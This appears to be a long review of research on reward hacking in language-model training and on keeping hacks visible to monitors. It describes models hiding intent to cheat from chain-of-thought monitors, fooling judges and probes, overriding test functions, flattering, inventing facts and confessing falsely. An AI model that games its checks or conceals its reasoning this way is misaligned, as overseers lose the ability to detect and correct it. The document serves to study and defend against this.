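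OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning that shows an intent to hack can lead it to hide the intent and keep hacking. Zhou and Tao (2026) summarise the result in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*: a penalty on suspicious reasoning can remove the visible evidence faster than it removes the behaviour. OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that check the model's output and not its reasoning.

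That separation proved imperfect, because training pressure on the output can also change the reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes toy environments in which researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated, and the model stopped mentioning it in its reasoning too. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* gives two reasons. First, a model that learns to make its output look safe may generalise this to everything it writes. Second, because reasoning influences the output that follows, safe-looking reasoning tends to come before safe-looking output, so training reinforces both. The Beam developers' judge, which gave zero to passes it classed as hacks, could have this effect even if it never read the reasoning.

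Zhou and Tao tested whether a monitor's score shows that training against it has worked. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on coding problems that it could pass by hard-coding the visible test, and lowered the reward when a monitor rated an attempt as suspicious. Each monitor had already distinguished hacks from honest solutions moderately well in stored attempts. They measured the true rate of hacking with hidden tests that did not affect the reward.

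With two of the monitors, the median suspicion score at the end of training was zero in all six runs, although the model hacked in 9 to 16 percent of attempts in three runs and 88 to 94 percent in the other three. Runs with the same monitor differed only in their random seed, so whether the model hacked occasionally or almost always was due to chance. A third monitor's scores were near zero from the first recorded step, even though the model ended up hacking in over 95 percent of attempts in every run. During training, this monitor read the model at a different point from the one used in the initial test it had passed.

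These runs used a very weak KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model. Earlier work on a similar setup found that models could stay honest if both this penalty and the monitor's penalty were high enough. So training against a monitor can work, but the developer can't use the same monitor to check whether it did.

### A penalty that wasn't aimed at the reasoning

Golechha and colleagues found hidden hacking in runs that had no monitor in the reward. In some runs, they added a KL penalty, which developers often use to keep a model's text readable. Models trained with the penalty still learned to hack, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, and the hack appeared only in the answer. This happened even though the prompt required their reasoning to match their output.

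The same team's June 2026 follow-up for UK AISI found the effect in all three repeated runs with Olmo 32B. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B, though that model's reasoning already failed to match its hacking about 70 percent of the time without the penalty, compared with close to 100 percent with it.

The penalty works like a small charge on each token, a word or piece of a word, that the model writes:

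charge = β × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model would open its reasoning with a plan to exit early once in 1,000 attempts, and the trained model does so half the time. At a β of 0.02, the value used in these runs, that opening costs 0.02 × log(500), or about 0.12. An opening about sorting the trains by arrival time costs nothing if both models are equally likely to write it.

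The line of code that exits early also incurs a charge, but it earns the reward for passing. If the model can produce that line without first writing down the plan, the plan costs something and earns nothing. Training can then remove the plan and keep the hack. The researchers consider this the most likely explanation, though they haven't traced it inside the model. It predicts different results under different conditions:

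| Does the model need to write out the hack to find it? | KL penalty | Expected reasoning when the model hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | On or off | Describes the hack |
| No | On | Describes an honest attempt |
| No | Off | Usually describes the hack, but may drift |

Many known hacks don't require written reasoning. When the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on collections of exploitable tasks, including ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie, the models could almost always come up with the hack without it. It is less clear how common the penalty is in production. Most open training recipes for leading models, such as DeepSeek's and Kimi's, include something like it, but some newer methods leave it out, and closed labs don't publish this detail. The researchers argue that a company claiming not to train on its models' reasoning should also report indirect pressures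 of this kind.

Applying the penalty only to the final output roughly halved the mismatch between reasoning and behaviour. Deducting 0.5 when the reasoning didn't match the output removed nearly all of the mismatch. The deduction was small compared with the reward of 4 for a successful hack, and it didn't discourage hacking because a model that described its hack kept the full reward.

But the models that hacked openly were about three times as misaligned in other tests as those whose reasoning hid the hack. A model that thinks through a hack may learn a more general lesson from it than one that has memorised a trick. If so, keeping hacks visible helps the developer find them but makes any that are missed more harmful. Part of the difference could come from the tests, though, because misalignment may be harder to detect in a model that doesn't reason openly about its goals, as Golechha and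 colleagues had warned earlier.

### Fewer hacks, but harder to see

Instructions can have a similar effect without any training. In another 2026 experiment, researchers gave a Qwen coding model 164 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. They counted a program as a hack if it passed those tests, and had Claude Sonnet 4 look for signs of the hack in the model's reasoning. They tried 11 prompts and published results for four. Multiplying the hack rate by the share that the monitor missed gives the last column:

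| What the prompt emphasised | Programs that were hacks | Hacks the monitor caught | Undetected hacks, as a share of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, thoughtful reasoning | 3.7% | 41.7% | 2.2% |
| Avoiding hard-coded answers | 4.0% | 61.5% | 1.5% |
| Tests outrank the written description | 6.8% | 72.7% | 1.9% |
| Hard-coding is encouraged | 23.1% | 93.7% | 1.5% |

Prompts that led to fewer hacks generally made the remaining ones harder to catch. Between the last row and the first, the hacks the monitor caught fell from about 21.6 to 1.5 percent of programs, while undetected hacks didn't fall at all. A developer who counted only flagged programs would conclude that the careful prompt had almost eliminated hacking.

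The detection rates are rough because 3.7 percent of 164 problems is only about six hacks per run through the set. Some of these programs may be honest mistakes. A model that carefully analyzes a wrong test may infer the wrong rule from it, and its reasoning would then show no sign of cheating because none was intended. That reasoning would be as unhelpful to a developer looking for broken tests as reasoning that hid a deliberate hack.

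The researchers also finetuned the model on hacks that the monitor had missed. Without an inoculation prompt, the finetuned model hacked in 5.4 percent of cases, and the monitor caught 33.6 percent of the hacks. An inoculation prompt instructing the model to hack lowered the hack rate to 3.1 percent, but the monitor still caught only 40.2 percent of the hacks. With another prompt, which instructed the model not to mention inconsistencies in the tests, the hack rate was 5.6 percent, but the monitor caught 59.3 percent of the hacks, compared with 49.7 percent for the original model.

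Inoculation can therefore reduce concealment as well as hacking, but in this experiment each prompt mainly reduced the behaviour it asked for. Undetected hacks made up 3.6 percent of programs without inoculation, 1.9 percent with the prompt about hacking, and 2.3 percent with the prompt about silence. A third prompt told the model both to pass all the tests and not to comment on any mismatch with the specification. It did no better than the prompt about hacking. The model hacked in 4.2 percent of programs, and 49.4 percent of those hacks were caught, leaving undetected hacks in 2.1 percent of programs.

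### When a reward for honesty produces disclaimers

Rewarding a model for honesty encourages it to show signs of a hack instead of punishing it for them, but the model can learn to produce those signs whether or not it has anything to report. In the February 2026 run that Anthropic rolled back, Claude Mythos Preview gamed its honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

A reward for confessions has the same weakness if the judge gives credit for admitting problems but rarely checks whether they exist. Suppose a model hacks in 10 percent of its attempts. If it confesses to 90 percent of its hacks and falsely confesses in 5 percent of honest attempts, two-thirds of its confessions are true, and reviewers can use them to find flawed environments. If it instead learns to confess something in 95 percent of hacked attempts and 90 percent of honest ones, it confesses to more of its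 hacks, but only about one confession in ten is true, which is about the same rate reviewers would get by choosing attempts at random.

Training therefore has to penalize both false and vague confessions. "The tests may not cover every case" is true of almost any program, so a judge that checks only accuracy would accept it. A useful confession specifies the line or action that made the answer pass. Turpin and colleagues' model ended up mentioning cues indiscriminately, though OpenAI's confession training didn't have this effect.

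Questioning a model during training can also teach it to lie. During reinforcement learning, Anthropic asked six models, built to behave better when they thought someone was monitoring them, why they had complied with requests. The results could be better or worse than ordinary training, depending on whether the wording of the questions led the model to learn honest or deceptive answers. A developer therefore can't assume that rewarding good explanations will favour true ones.

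### Reasoning that misleads the monitor

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor without concealing anything. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that models, like people, sometimes settle on a choice and then look for reasons to justify it. They used reinforcement learning to teach Llama 3 8B one kind of choice, such as taking a smaller payoff now instead of a larger one later, then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. As training progressed, the model followed the principles less and wrote more strained arguments that its choice was consistent with them. In an experiment on harmful requests, it argued that a racist essay would be good for society because anger would raise awareness of racism.

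The monitor was a copy of the original Llama model. In a growing number of cases, it correctly detected a violation when given only the answer but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made this error in no more than two of about 60 cases, however long the model had trained. Developers often use small monitors because they are cheap and fast, so avoiding this error is partly a matter of cost.

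Training a model to report its reasoning more faithfully wouldn't necessarily help in these cases, because the reasoning may already be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Anthropic suspects motivated reasoning in the incidents where its models gained access to real systems. The models had been told their environments were simulated, and when they later found evidence of the real internet, they may have interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing this. A model in that state could sincerely report in a confession that nothing had gone wrong.

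One precaution is to run the monitor twice, once on the answer alone and once with the reasoning. If the monitor flags a violation in the first run but approves the attempt in the second, the attempt should go to a larger model or a person. This would have caught exactly the cases that Howe and Carroll counted. It wouldn't help with hacks that look innocent without the reasoning, because the monitor could detect those only from the reasoning itself.

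### What current models write down

The evidence in early 2026 was fairly encouraging. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which limited their ability to hide anything there. But by December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that in tests of unreleased models, many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than expected.

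Current models need to write down much less of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The best model tested before it could only solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't measure how often models omit content without being asked. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the growing difficulty of monitoring as a general problem for oversight, because developers commonly use one AI agent to read the actions and reasoning of another.

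The developers' own findings agree with this. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told a monitor was watching. But when its agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs, their reasoning still showed what they were doing, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully altered the reasoning itself.

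Monitors in the reward are only part of the explanation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) examined two abilities that make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence: solving problems without it and controlling what it contains. Models whose base versions were better at predicting text were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning.

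So even a developer who never rewards or penalises reasoning can expect it to become less useful for monitoring as the base model improves. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for this link and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their figures, as OpenAI has done. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies, since a model that can work silently may still write its reasoning down. But they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

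This probably matters least for crude hacks. A model could already produce an early exit without writing about it, and any reviewer can see the line in the code. It matters more for hacks that take planning, such as tuning a program to an evaluation's examples, because the written reasoning was often the best evidence that the model had done so deliberately. UK AISI still considers monitors useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But as models become able to do more without writing, fewer hacks will need long written reasoning.

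### How developers can keep the signs

A developer can keep some monitors out of the reward and use them only to decide when to stop training and which environments to repair. Those decisions still put some pressure on the model, but much less than a monitor in the reward would. If a developer consults the monitor 20 times in a run and each time only chooses whether to continue or go back, the monitor contributes at most 20 bits of information to training. A monitor in the reward influences every attempt, and a long run can contain millions. Choosing which environments to repair adds some information, but still far less than scoring every attempt.

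Keeping a monitor separate from training takes care. Anthropic accidentally trained on some chains of thought and had to build technical safeguards to make this less likely. Penalties on the output can also affect the reasoning, and a KL penalty can discourage honest descriptions even when no monitor is involved. A separate monitor also doesn't help if the model no longer needs to write out its reasoning. Present evidence still favours keeping the reasoning out of the reward, because that avoids a known cause of hidden hacking with little downside, but it doesn't guarantee that hacks will stay visible.

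Rewarding reports separately from answers, as OpenAI does with confessions, removes a reason for the model to lie about a hack. The UK experiment with the KL penalty suggests that a reward for accurate description can also counteract other pressures. But a separate reward doesn't stop the model from learning to write whatever kind of report its judge scores highest, such as a long list of disclaimers.

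Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward that doesn't need a judge. After ordinary training, they add a stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, measured by mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty about the output given the reasoning

If a model hacks half the time, reasoning that always reveals whether it hacked provides one bit of information about that, while reasoning that reads the same either way provides none. Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and all three became easier to monitor.

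This is the most promising of the remedies for reasoning that has already become uninformative, and it avoids revealing to the model which behaviour a monitor checks for. But under stronger pressure, a model might find patterns of reasoning that predict its output but are hard for people to understand. The method also doesn't correct motivated reasoning, which can predict the output while giving bad reasons for it.

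A developer can check a model's reports against hacks it already knows about, whatever it chooses to reward. Constantin reports that the UK institute caught five models cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked. The institute could tell only because it had other evidence. Roth and colleagues' planted hacks provide such evidence automatically, because a program records each use. A developer could include a few in every run, without rewarding or penalising what the model says about them, and track the share that the model reports. It could also use sound environments, where any report of a hack is false, to check whether the model had started to confess indiscriminately.

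If the model keeps using the planted hacks but reports them less often, its reports are becoming less reliable, even if its honesty score is still rising. If it reports 60 out of 60 planted hacks, it could still be missing up to about 5 percent of similar hacks, and the result is weak evidence about other kinds. For example, a model may report a conspicuous file of answers but not think to mention that it tuned its code to the examples.

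## What happens when the strategies are tried on the same tasks

Most of the experiments described so far test a single remedy, and each uses its own tasks and measure of success, so nobody can rank the remedies by comparing their results. A few studies apply several remedies to the same model in the same environment. The most detailed series began in late 2025 with *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, in which Wong compared penalties, screening and inoculation prompting. A penalty lowers the reward of any attempt that a monitor flags, while screening drops the flagged attempt from the training update.

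### A test that the model can replace

Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, worked on medium and hard programming problems without writing out its reasoning. Usable code earned 0.5 points even if it was wrong, and a correct program earned 3 more. Each prompt included the name of the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(). If the model's program defined a function with that name, its version replaced the real one, so an empty function was enough to pass.

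The prompt didn't mention that this was possible. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09 percent of attempts. In every untreated run, the model discovered the hack, usually after 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the models hacked in about 79 percent of evaluation attempts. In another 14 percent, they solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test. The test function had other names in the evaluation, so the models had learned more than to write a function called run_tests().

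One outside user reports that the experiment replicates. Another saw almost no hacking in a run without any remedy, and no one in the public discussion explains why.

### Penalty, screening and inoculation

The benchmark used four kinds of monitor:

- The ground-truth monitor ran the complete tests and flagged any program that passed only its own version of them.
- The lowered-accuracy monitors started from the same labels but flipped some at random, so that they were right 90 or 70 percent of the time.
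- The probe was a small classifier that read the model's internal activations. It had learned from examples of hacks in this same environment.
- The judge was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, with a prompt describing common hacks.

Each treatment had three runs. In the table, the hack rate comes from problems with the loophole open, and honest performance from problems without it:

| Treatment during training | Hacking afterwards | Honest performance |
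|---|---|---|
| None, before any training | About 0% | About 12% of problems solved |
| Loophole removed | About 0% | The standard for comparison |
| Loophole open, no remedy | 79% | Worse than the standard |
| Ground truth, penalty | About 0% | Better than the standard |
| Ground truth, screening | 0.9% | Better than the standard |
| 90% accuracy, penalty | 15% on average, with one run hacking | Worse than with ground truth |
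| Lowered accuracy, screening | Less reliable than the penalty | Slightly better than with the penalty |
| Probe, penalty | 0% | Better than with the judge |
| Probe, screening | One run of three hacked | Better than with the judge |
| Judge, penalty | Much reduced | Worse than with the probe |
| Judge, screening | Two runs of three hacked | Worse than with the probe |
| Inoculation prompting | From low to almost total, depending on the run | Lowest with the prompt that protected best |

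Penalties prevented hacking more reliably than screening. Four screening runs ended with hack rates above 20 percent, compared with one penalty run. At the same monitor accuracy, screening damaged programming skill slightly less, with a difference of about 2.3 percentage points. This is probably because a false alarm in screening only removes a good attempt from training, whereas a penalty teaches the model to avoid it.

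The inoculation prompts ranged from a general one, which made passing the tests the model's sole objective, to one that explained exactly how to replace the test function. A combination of the two gave the best protection but reduced performance the most. One run with the general prompt never learned to hack during training, so a low hack rate afterwards would not show that the prompt had inoculated the model.

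*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a later study with a different setup, also found that inoculation gave partial and inconsistent protection. The untreated model hacked in 49.8 percent of attempts under the prompt used in training. After inoculation, the average rate was between 23 and 45 percent, depending on the test prompt. The paper's own method, a variant of the KL penalty, suppressed hacking even under the training prompt. Khalifa and colleagues prevented hacking much more effectively with a prompt that named the exact hack, but honest performance fell in their study too.

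### Why the same treatment gives different results

Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a lot of it. Rewarded hacks lead to more hacks, so a small early difference can decide the outcome. The random seed determines the order of the problems, and a few hacks that the monitor misses early can be enough to push a run toward heavy hacking.

In one screening run, the monitor became less accurate and began removing over half of all attempts. The few hacks it missed then made up a large share of the remaining attempts, and the model soon learned to hack almost every time. This can happen even if the monitor still catches most hacks, because correct answers are rare and few of the other remaining attempts score as well as the hacks.

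Three runs are too few to measure a process like this. The only penalty run that ended above 20 percent used the 90 percent accurate monitor, although the 70 percent accurate one should have been worse. The budget limited the number of runs, since the first round alone cost $7,909.

Wong, Engels and Nanda repeated the work in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), with ten runs per treatment and 400 steps instead of 200. Ground-truth screening, which had looked almost perfect, now failed in four of ten runs. If the true failure rate is 40 percent, three runs will all succeed about 22 percent of the time, so the first result could easily have been luck. The longer training also gave hacking more time to appear.

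### How perfect screening can fail

A model could learn to hack even when every successful hack was excluded from its updates. Wong and colleagues point out that the monitor flagged an attempt only if it replaced the test and also failed the real tests. Attempts that replaced the test but solved the problem correctly stayed in training and earned full reward.

Screening can even make replacing the test look like a good strategy. Suppose 80 of 100 attempts leave the test alone, and 16 of them are correct. The other 20 replace it, and 4 of them are correct. Screening removes the 16 incorrect attempts that replaced the test, so all the remaining attempts that replaced it are correct, compared with one in five of those that left it alone. Training then favours replacing the test, even though doing so didn't help the model solve anything. Some attempts fail even their replacement tests, which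 weakens this effect. A penalty avoids the problem because the 16 hacks count against replacing the test.

A monitor should look for attempts to cheat as well as successful cheating. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labeled 173,561 coding attempts by this standard, so deleting a failing test counted as cheating even if the program still failed. Monitors trained on these labels detected cheating substantially better than monitors trained only on successful exploits. The researchers then used a monitor of the model's internal activations to penalize cheating heavily during reinforcement learning with Qwen3-8B. The share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent, and the model still produced honest, correct solutions.

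These models' prompts permitted shortcuts because, with a neutral prompt, the models took them in only 0.9 percent of 4,000 attempts. The experiment shows that a penalty can suppress a hack the monitor is well equipped to detect, but it is weaker evidence about a model that discovers a new hack.

### How accurate does a monitor have to be?

In the ten-run experiments, Wong and colleagues tested monitors that weren't tailored to the specific hack. Their main probe was trained on examples of deception and flattery unrelated to the environment, and their judge's prompt described reward hacking only in general terms. When either monitor was used as a penalty, the model still learned to hack in most runs. The earlier probe had worked much better because it had been trained on this hack.

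Part of the failure comes from simple arithmetic. Let s be the model's chance of solving a problem honestly, r the share of hacks the monitor flags, f the share of honest attempts it flags by mistake, and w the penalty as a multiple of the reward for a correct answer. If an unflagged hack always passes, an honest attempt earns more on average when

w × (r − f) > 1 − s

With a 90 percent accurate monitor and w equal to 1, the left side is 0.8. Honest work then has a higher expected reward only on problems the model solves more than 20 percent of the time, and 20 percent was its average success rate on the training problems at the start.

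The realistic monitors fell further short of the accuracy needed to make honesty the better strategy. On stored examples, the judge flagged 67 percent of hacks and 3.5 percent of honest attempts, while the probe flagged 51 percent of hacks and 9.6 percent of honest attempts. By the same formula, the model would have to solve about 36 percent of attempts at a problem for honesty to earn more reward than hacking under the judge, and 59 percent under the probe. Hacking was therefore the better strategy on an average problem even before the model had learned to evade either monitor.

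The formula suggests catching more hacks, increasing the penalty, or using problems that the model can solve. Wong and colleagues tried all three. Catching more hacks and raising the penalty both reduced hacking but also increased the incentive to evade the monitor. In one setup, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer. In 40 percent of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and wrote useless programs, such as one that printed "Hello, world!", because they avoided the penalty.

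Easier problems had no such drawback in the coding environment. On problems where 49 percent of the model's initial attempts succeeded, only 60 percent of untreated runs learned to hack, while all of them did on the harder set, where 20 percent succeeded. Hacking also started about 70 steps later, and doubling the length of training hardly changed the result. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which training reinforces a hack less when more of the other attempts pass. But a developer who wants to teach hard skills can't train only on easy problems.

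### Accuracy that doesn't last

Training can also make a monitor less accurate. To see how much this mattered, Wong and colleagues compared the probe and judge with simulated monitors that made random mistakes. The simulated monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy did as well as the probe and judge or better, even when the probe and judge had been more accurate at the start. A model can't exploit random mistakes because nothing it writes makes them more likely.

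A real judge makes mistakes that the model can learn to cause. During training against the judge, the share of hacks followed by an explanation of the code rose from 5 to 29 percent, and the share that printed labeled test results rose from 5 to 21 percent. Both features were slightly more common in hacks the judge missed, although its instructions included a warning not to trust comments and explanations. These correlations were very weak, so neither feature alone can explain much of the judge's failure.

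The learned tricks also worked on judges that were not used in training. In three of the runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30 to 34 percent on the same attempts. A second judge may therefore be a less independent check than it appears.

More capable judges held up better during training. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were almost equally accurate on stored examples, at 85.7 and 85.2 percent. But models trained with Qwen as the judge solved 12.7 percent of test problems afterwards, compared with 19.4 percent for those trained with GLM. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen but made GLM worse. Accuracy on stored examples didn't predict which judge would work, so a developer needs to test a judge in a training run.

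### What happens to a probe

A model can evade a probe by writing different text or by representing the same text differently inside the network. Wong and colleagues measured the second effect as

drift = probe score in the trained model − probe score in the original model, for the same text

In the runs with the probe penalty, the model first wrote hacks that the probe already missed. Its internal representations shifted later, once hacking was common. With screening instead of a penalty, the representations did not measurably drift, though the model could still learn hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

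In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never learned to hack, but the probe still became much worse at detecting hacks. At first it flagged about 60 percent of attempts, all wrongly, and training reduced those false alarms by shifting the model's representations. Afterwards, the probe caught only 48 percent of stored hacks, down from 89 percent. A developer who looked only at the model's behaviour would have thought the run was a complete success.

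Another researcher who has worked on similar probes disputes that models learn specifically to fool the probes. The researcher argues that training on hacks changes whether the model regards hacks as deceptive, and that the probe's score falls because there is less deception to detect. In follow-up experiments, a model trained without a probe also showed drift of −0.17 and, in a quiz, became more likely to approve of replacing the tests. Ordinary finetuning on hacks from a run that had evaded the probe had almost the same effect as the original reinforcement learning.

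This may explain much of the drift in models that learned to hack, but not the drift in the run where hacking never appeared. If the model is adapting to the probe, reducing the pressure from the probe should help, but if what the model considers deceptive has changed, the remedy might need to be closer to inoculation.

Monitors based on a model's internal activity can still work after training. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes using a monitor built on the original model to adjust the trained model's activations while it writes. On 64 problems, detected hacks fell to zero and successful honest solutions rose from 12 to 14. The adjustment leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the hacking could return if the developer stopped applying it.

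### Flattery and invented facts

Two conference versions of the benchmark extended it beyond code. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, presented at ICLR 2026, added a medical conversation environment. In the version that Wong and colleagues describe, the patient ends with a leading question that suggests a diagnosis, and the suggestion is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a real physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion. It learned to agree with patients even though a correct answer earned twice as much, presumably because agreeing was easier.

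The ICML version, also called *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, added the task of writing one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The grader scored the number of facts, the share that were true and the writing quality, but gave double weight to the number of facts. The untreated model invented dates, places and awards. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 out of 1, while its accuracy score fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

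Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned from the coding environment. They made the monitors more sensitive, used easier problems, and either chose a stronger judge or replaced the probe's penalty with screening. The table gives the change in hacking compared with no monitor:

| Environment | Basic probe | Improved probe | Basic judge | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversation | No reduction | −22.4 points | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
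| Biographies | No reduction | −9 points | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical environment, both improved monitors reduced flattery to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. On stored examples, the improved probe flagged 75 percent of flattering answers but also 48 percent of non-flattering ones. Screening can still work with this many false alarms as long as enough good attempts remain.

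The advice from the coding environment doesn't fully apply to the biography task. With the improved judge, the model stopped inventing facts, as the researchers defined it, but its accuracy score reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 after training with balanced weights. The probe caught only about 30 percent of the hacks that emerged in training, and the easier problems and screening made the probe slightly less effective.

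The ICML version's abstract reports reductions "from 70-100% to 0%". The November paper's abstract changes this claim to a return to pre-training levels "in some interventions", which describes the mixed results more accurately.

### Which intervention should a developer choose?

Wong and colleagues recommend large judges that are hard to fool, sensitive monitors, easier problems, and probes used for screening rather than for penalties. They suggest training the probes on examples of the hack itself where practical. They found that nothing fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance, and they don't consider monitoring a substitute for careful environment design.

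These results support a fairly narrow use of penalties. A penalty works well when the monitor recognises the hack reliably, but a developer with such a monitor can often repair the environment instead, which avoids training the model against the monitor. A penalty is more useful when the developer can recognise a hack but can't easily remove the opportunity for it, as with a grader that rewards flattery.

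Inoculation does poorly in these comparisons, partly because they measure whether a model still hacks and not whether its misbehaviour spreads beyond hacking. It did well when Jose and Stastny measured broad misalignment, so a developer worried mainly about sabotage or blackmail could rank the strategies differently.

The choice of model matters too. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on their puzzle environment, and only two learned to hack. Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to hack even after imitating examples that included some hacks. Wong and colleagues got all their benchmark results from one 4-billion-parameter model with its reasoning turned off, using hacks they had planted or could define in advance. A larger model might find subtler hacks, and one that wrote out its reasoning would give the monitor more to read.

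None of these comparisons includes disclosure. Turpin and colleagues tested disclosure training, but not penalties or inoculation. The closest thing to a disclosure test in 2026 is a baseline that Jiang and colleagues used. It adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes" to the model's work, then reads the resulting activations. Because the model doesn't choose the answer, this tests a monitor, not the model's honesty.

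A disclosure experiment would be fairly easy to run in the coding environment. After each attempt, the researchers could ask the model whether its program had replaced the test function and check the answer automatically. In one set of runs, they could reward honest answers separately from the task. In another, they could cancel the reward for a hack if the model admitted it. If the model admitted fewer hacks in the second set, the difference would measure how much less honest it becomes when developers penalize the hacks it confesses to.

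## What each strategy costs and how they combine

A strategy that works in a small experiment may cost too much in a production run. Nobody seems to have published a full account of the costs for any of the three strategies, so the available figures come from separate projects, some of which repaired benchmarks rather than training environments.

| Kind of cost | Hardening | Inoculation prompting | Disclosure |
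|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | High, because people judge flags and check repairs | Very low | Depends on the number of false reports |
| Computing | Audits and stronger grading | Attempts wasted on hacks | An extra report for each attempt, and a judge to score it |
| Delay | Weeks, if review falls behind | Little | Little, unless training waits for someone to check each report |
| Lost learning | Little, if repairs don't block honest work | Potentially large | Unknown |

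### Repairs cost more than searches

Searching for flaws is now cheap. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software fixes. Rajan then ran each successful attack alongside the reference solution to confirm that the two behaved differently. The model calls cost $14.36 in total.

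Repairs were harder. A model wrote tests to block the attacks, but 61.9 percent of them failed on the reference solution, so they would have marked honest solutions as wrong. A model judge reported that seven hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests showed that only one had. Rajan also reports that the maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. Afterwards, one-shot attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

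At 50 minutes each, 100 flawed tasks would take about 84 hours, which a large developer can easily manage. But a training environment can contain thousands of tasks, and the work continues as the model improves. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments. They audited its attempts every one to three days and merged 305 fixes into 114 environments during the run. They don't say how many hours this took, and Anthropic hasn't published staff hours for its month-long freeze either.

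Good repairs can remove exploits without making tasks harder to complete. When Thaman closed off shortcuts in a benchmark, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success hardly changed (83.2 percent before and 82.8 percent after). But repairs can go wrong. Zarov and colleagues had to fix 23 environments with faults such as checks that blocked legitimate programs or results that the model couldn't see.

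Grading becomes much more expensive when no program can check the answer. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates that grading 300 training steps with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost about $344,000 in search fees alone. The project instead used a grader based on a model's internal features, which cost about $3,800 in computing. However, a model may learn to fool such a grader, as happened with some of the probes that Wong and colleagues tested.

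Developers can also save money by choosing which attempts get the expensive check. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with the groups in which the fewest attempts had passed the cheap grader, because training reinforces a hack most when no other attempt in its group passes. In the coding environment where a model can replace its own tests, this brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps. With random checks under the same penalty and budget rule, the model still hacked in 36 to 56 percent of attempts. In the Countdown-Code puzzles, the targeted method used 28 percent as many expensive checks as a full audit, and the model's final accuracy was within about two points of the full audit's result.

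The size of the penalty also mattered. Targeted checks did no better than random ones when a caught hack earned the same reward as an ordinary failure. The method also depends on the resource-intensive check being reliable, so it can't help with a flaw that this check misses.

### What inoculation wastes

Writing an inoculation prompt takes little time, but the prompt can make the rest of training less useful. Once every attempt in a group passes by hacking, the group produces no update, so the developer is paying to run the environment without training the model.

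Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, each uses the same amount of computing, and the model begins to hack all the flawed ones at step 90 of a 200-step run. The flawed environments are then useless for the remaining 55 percent of the run, which wastes 5.5 percent of the total computing. If permission to hack makes the model start at step 30 instead, the waste rises to 8.5 percent. The model also misses whatever those environments would have taught it.

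Jose and Stastny warn that inoculation prompts can make hacking start earlier. Their documents describing hacking as acceptable had the same effect, and nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. Kohonen, who co-wrote the work on inoculation adapters, reports that inoculation also sped up hacking in Anthropic's research on production environments. The resulting model still hacked in almost 50 percent of its attempts when the test prompt told it not to.

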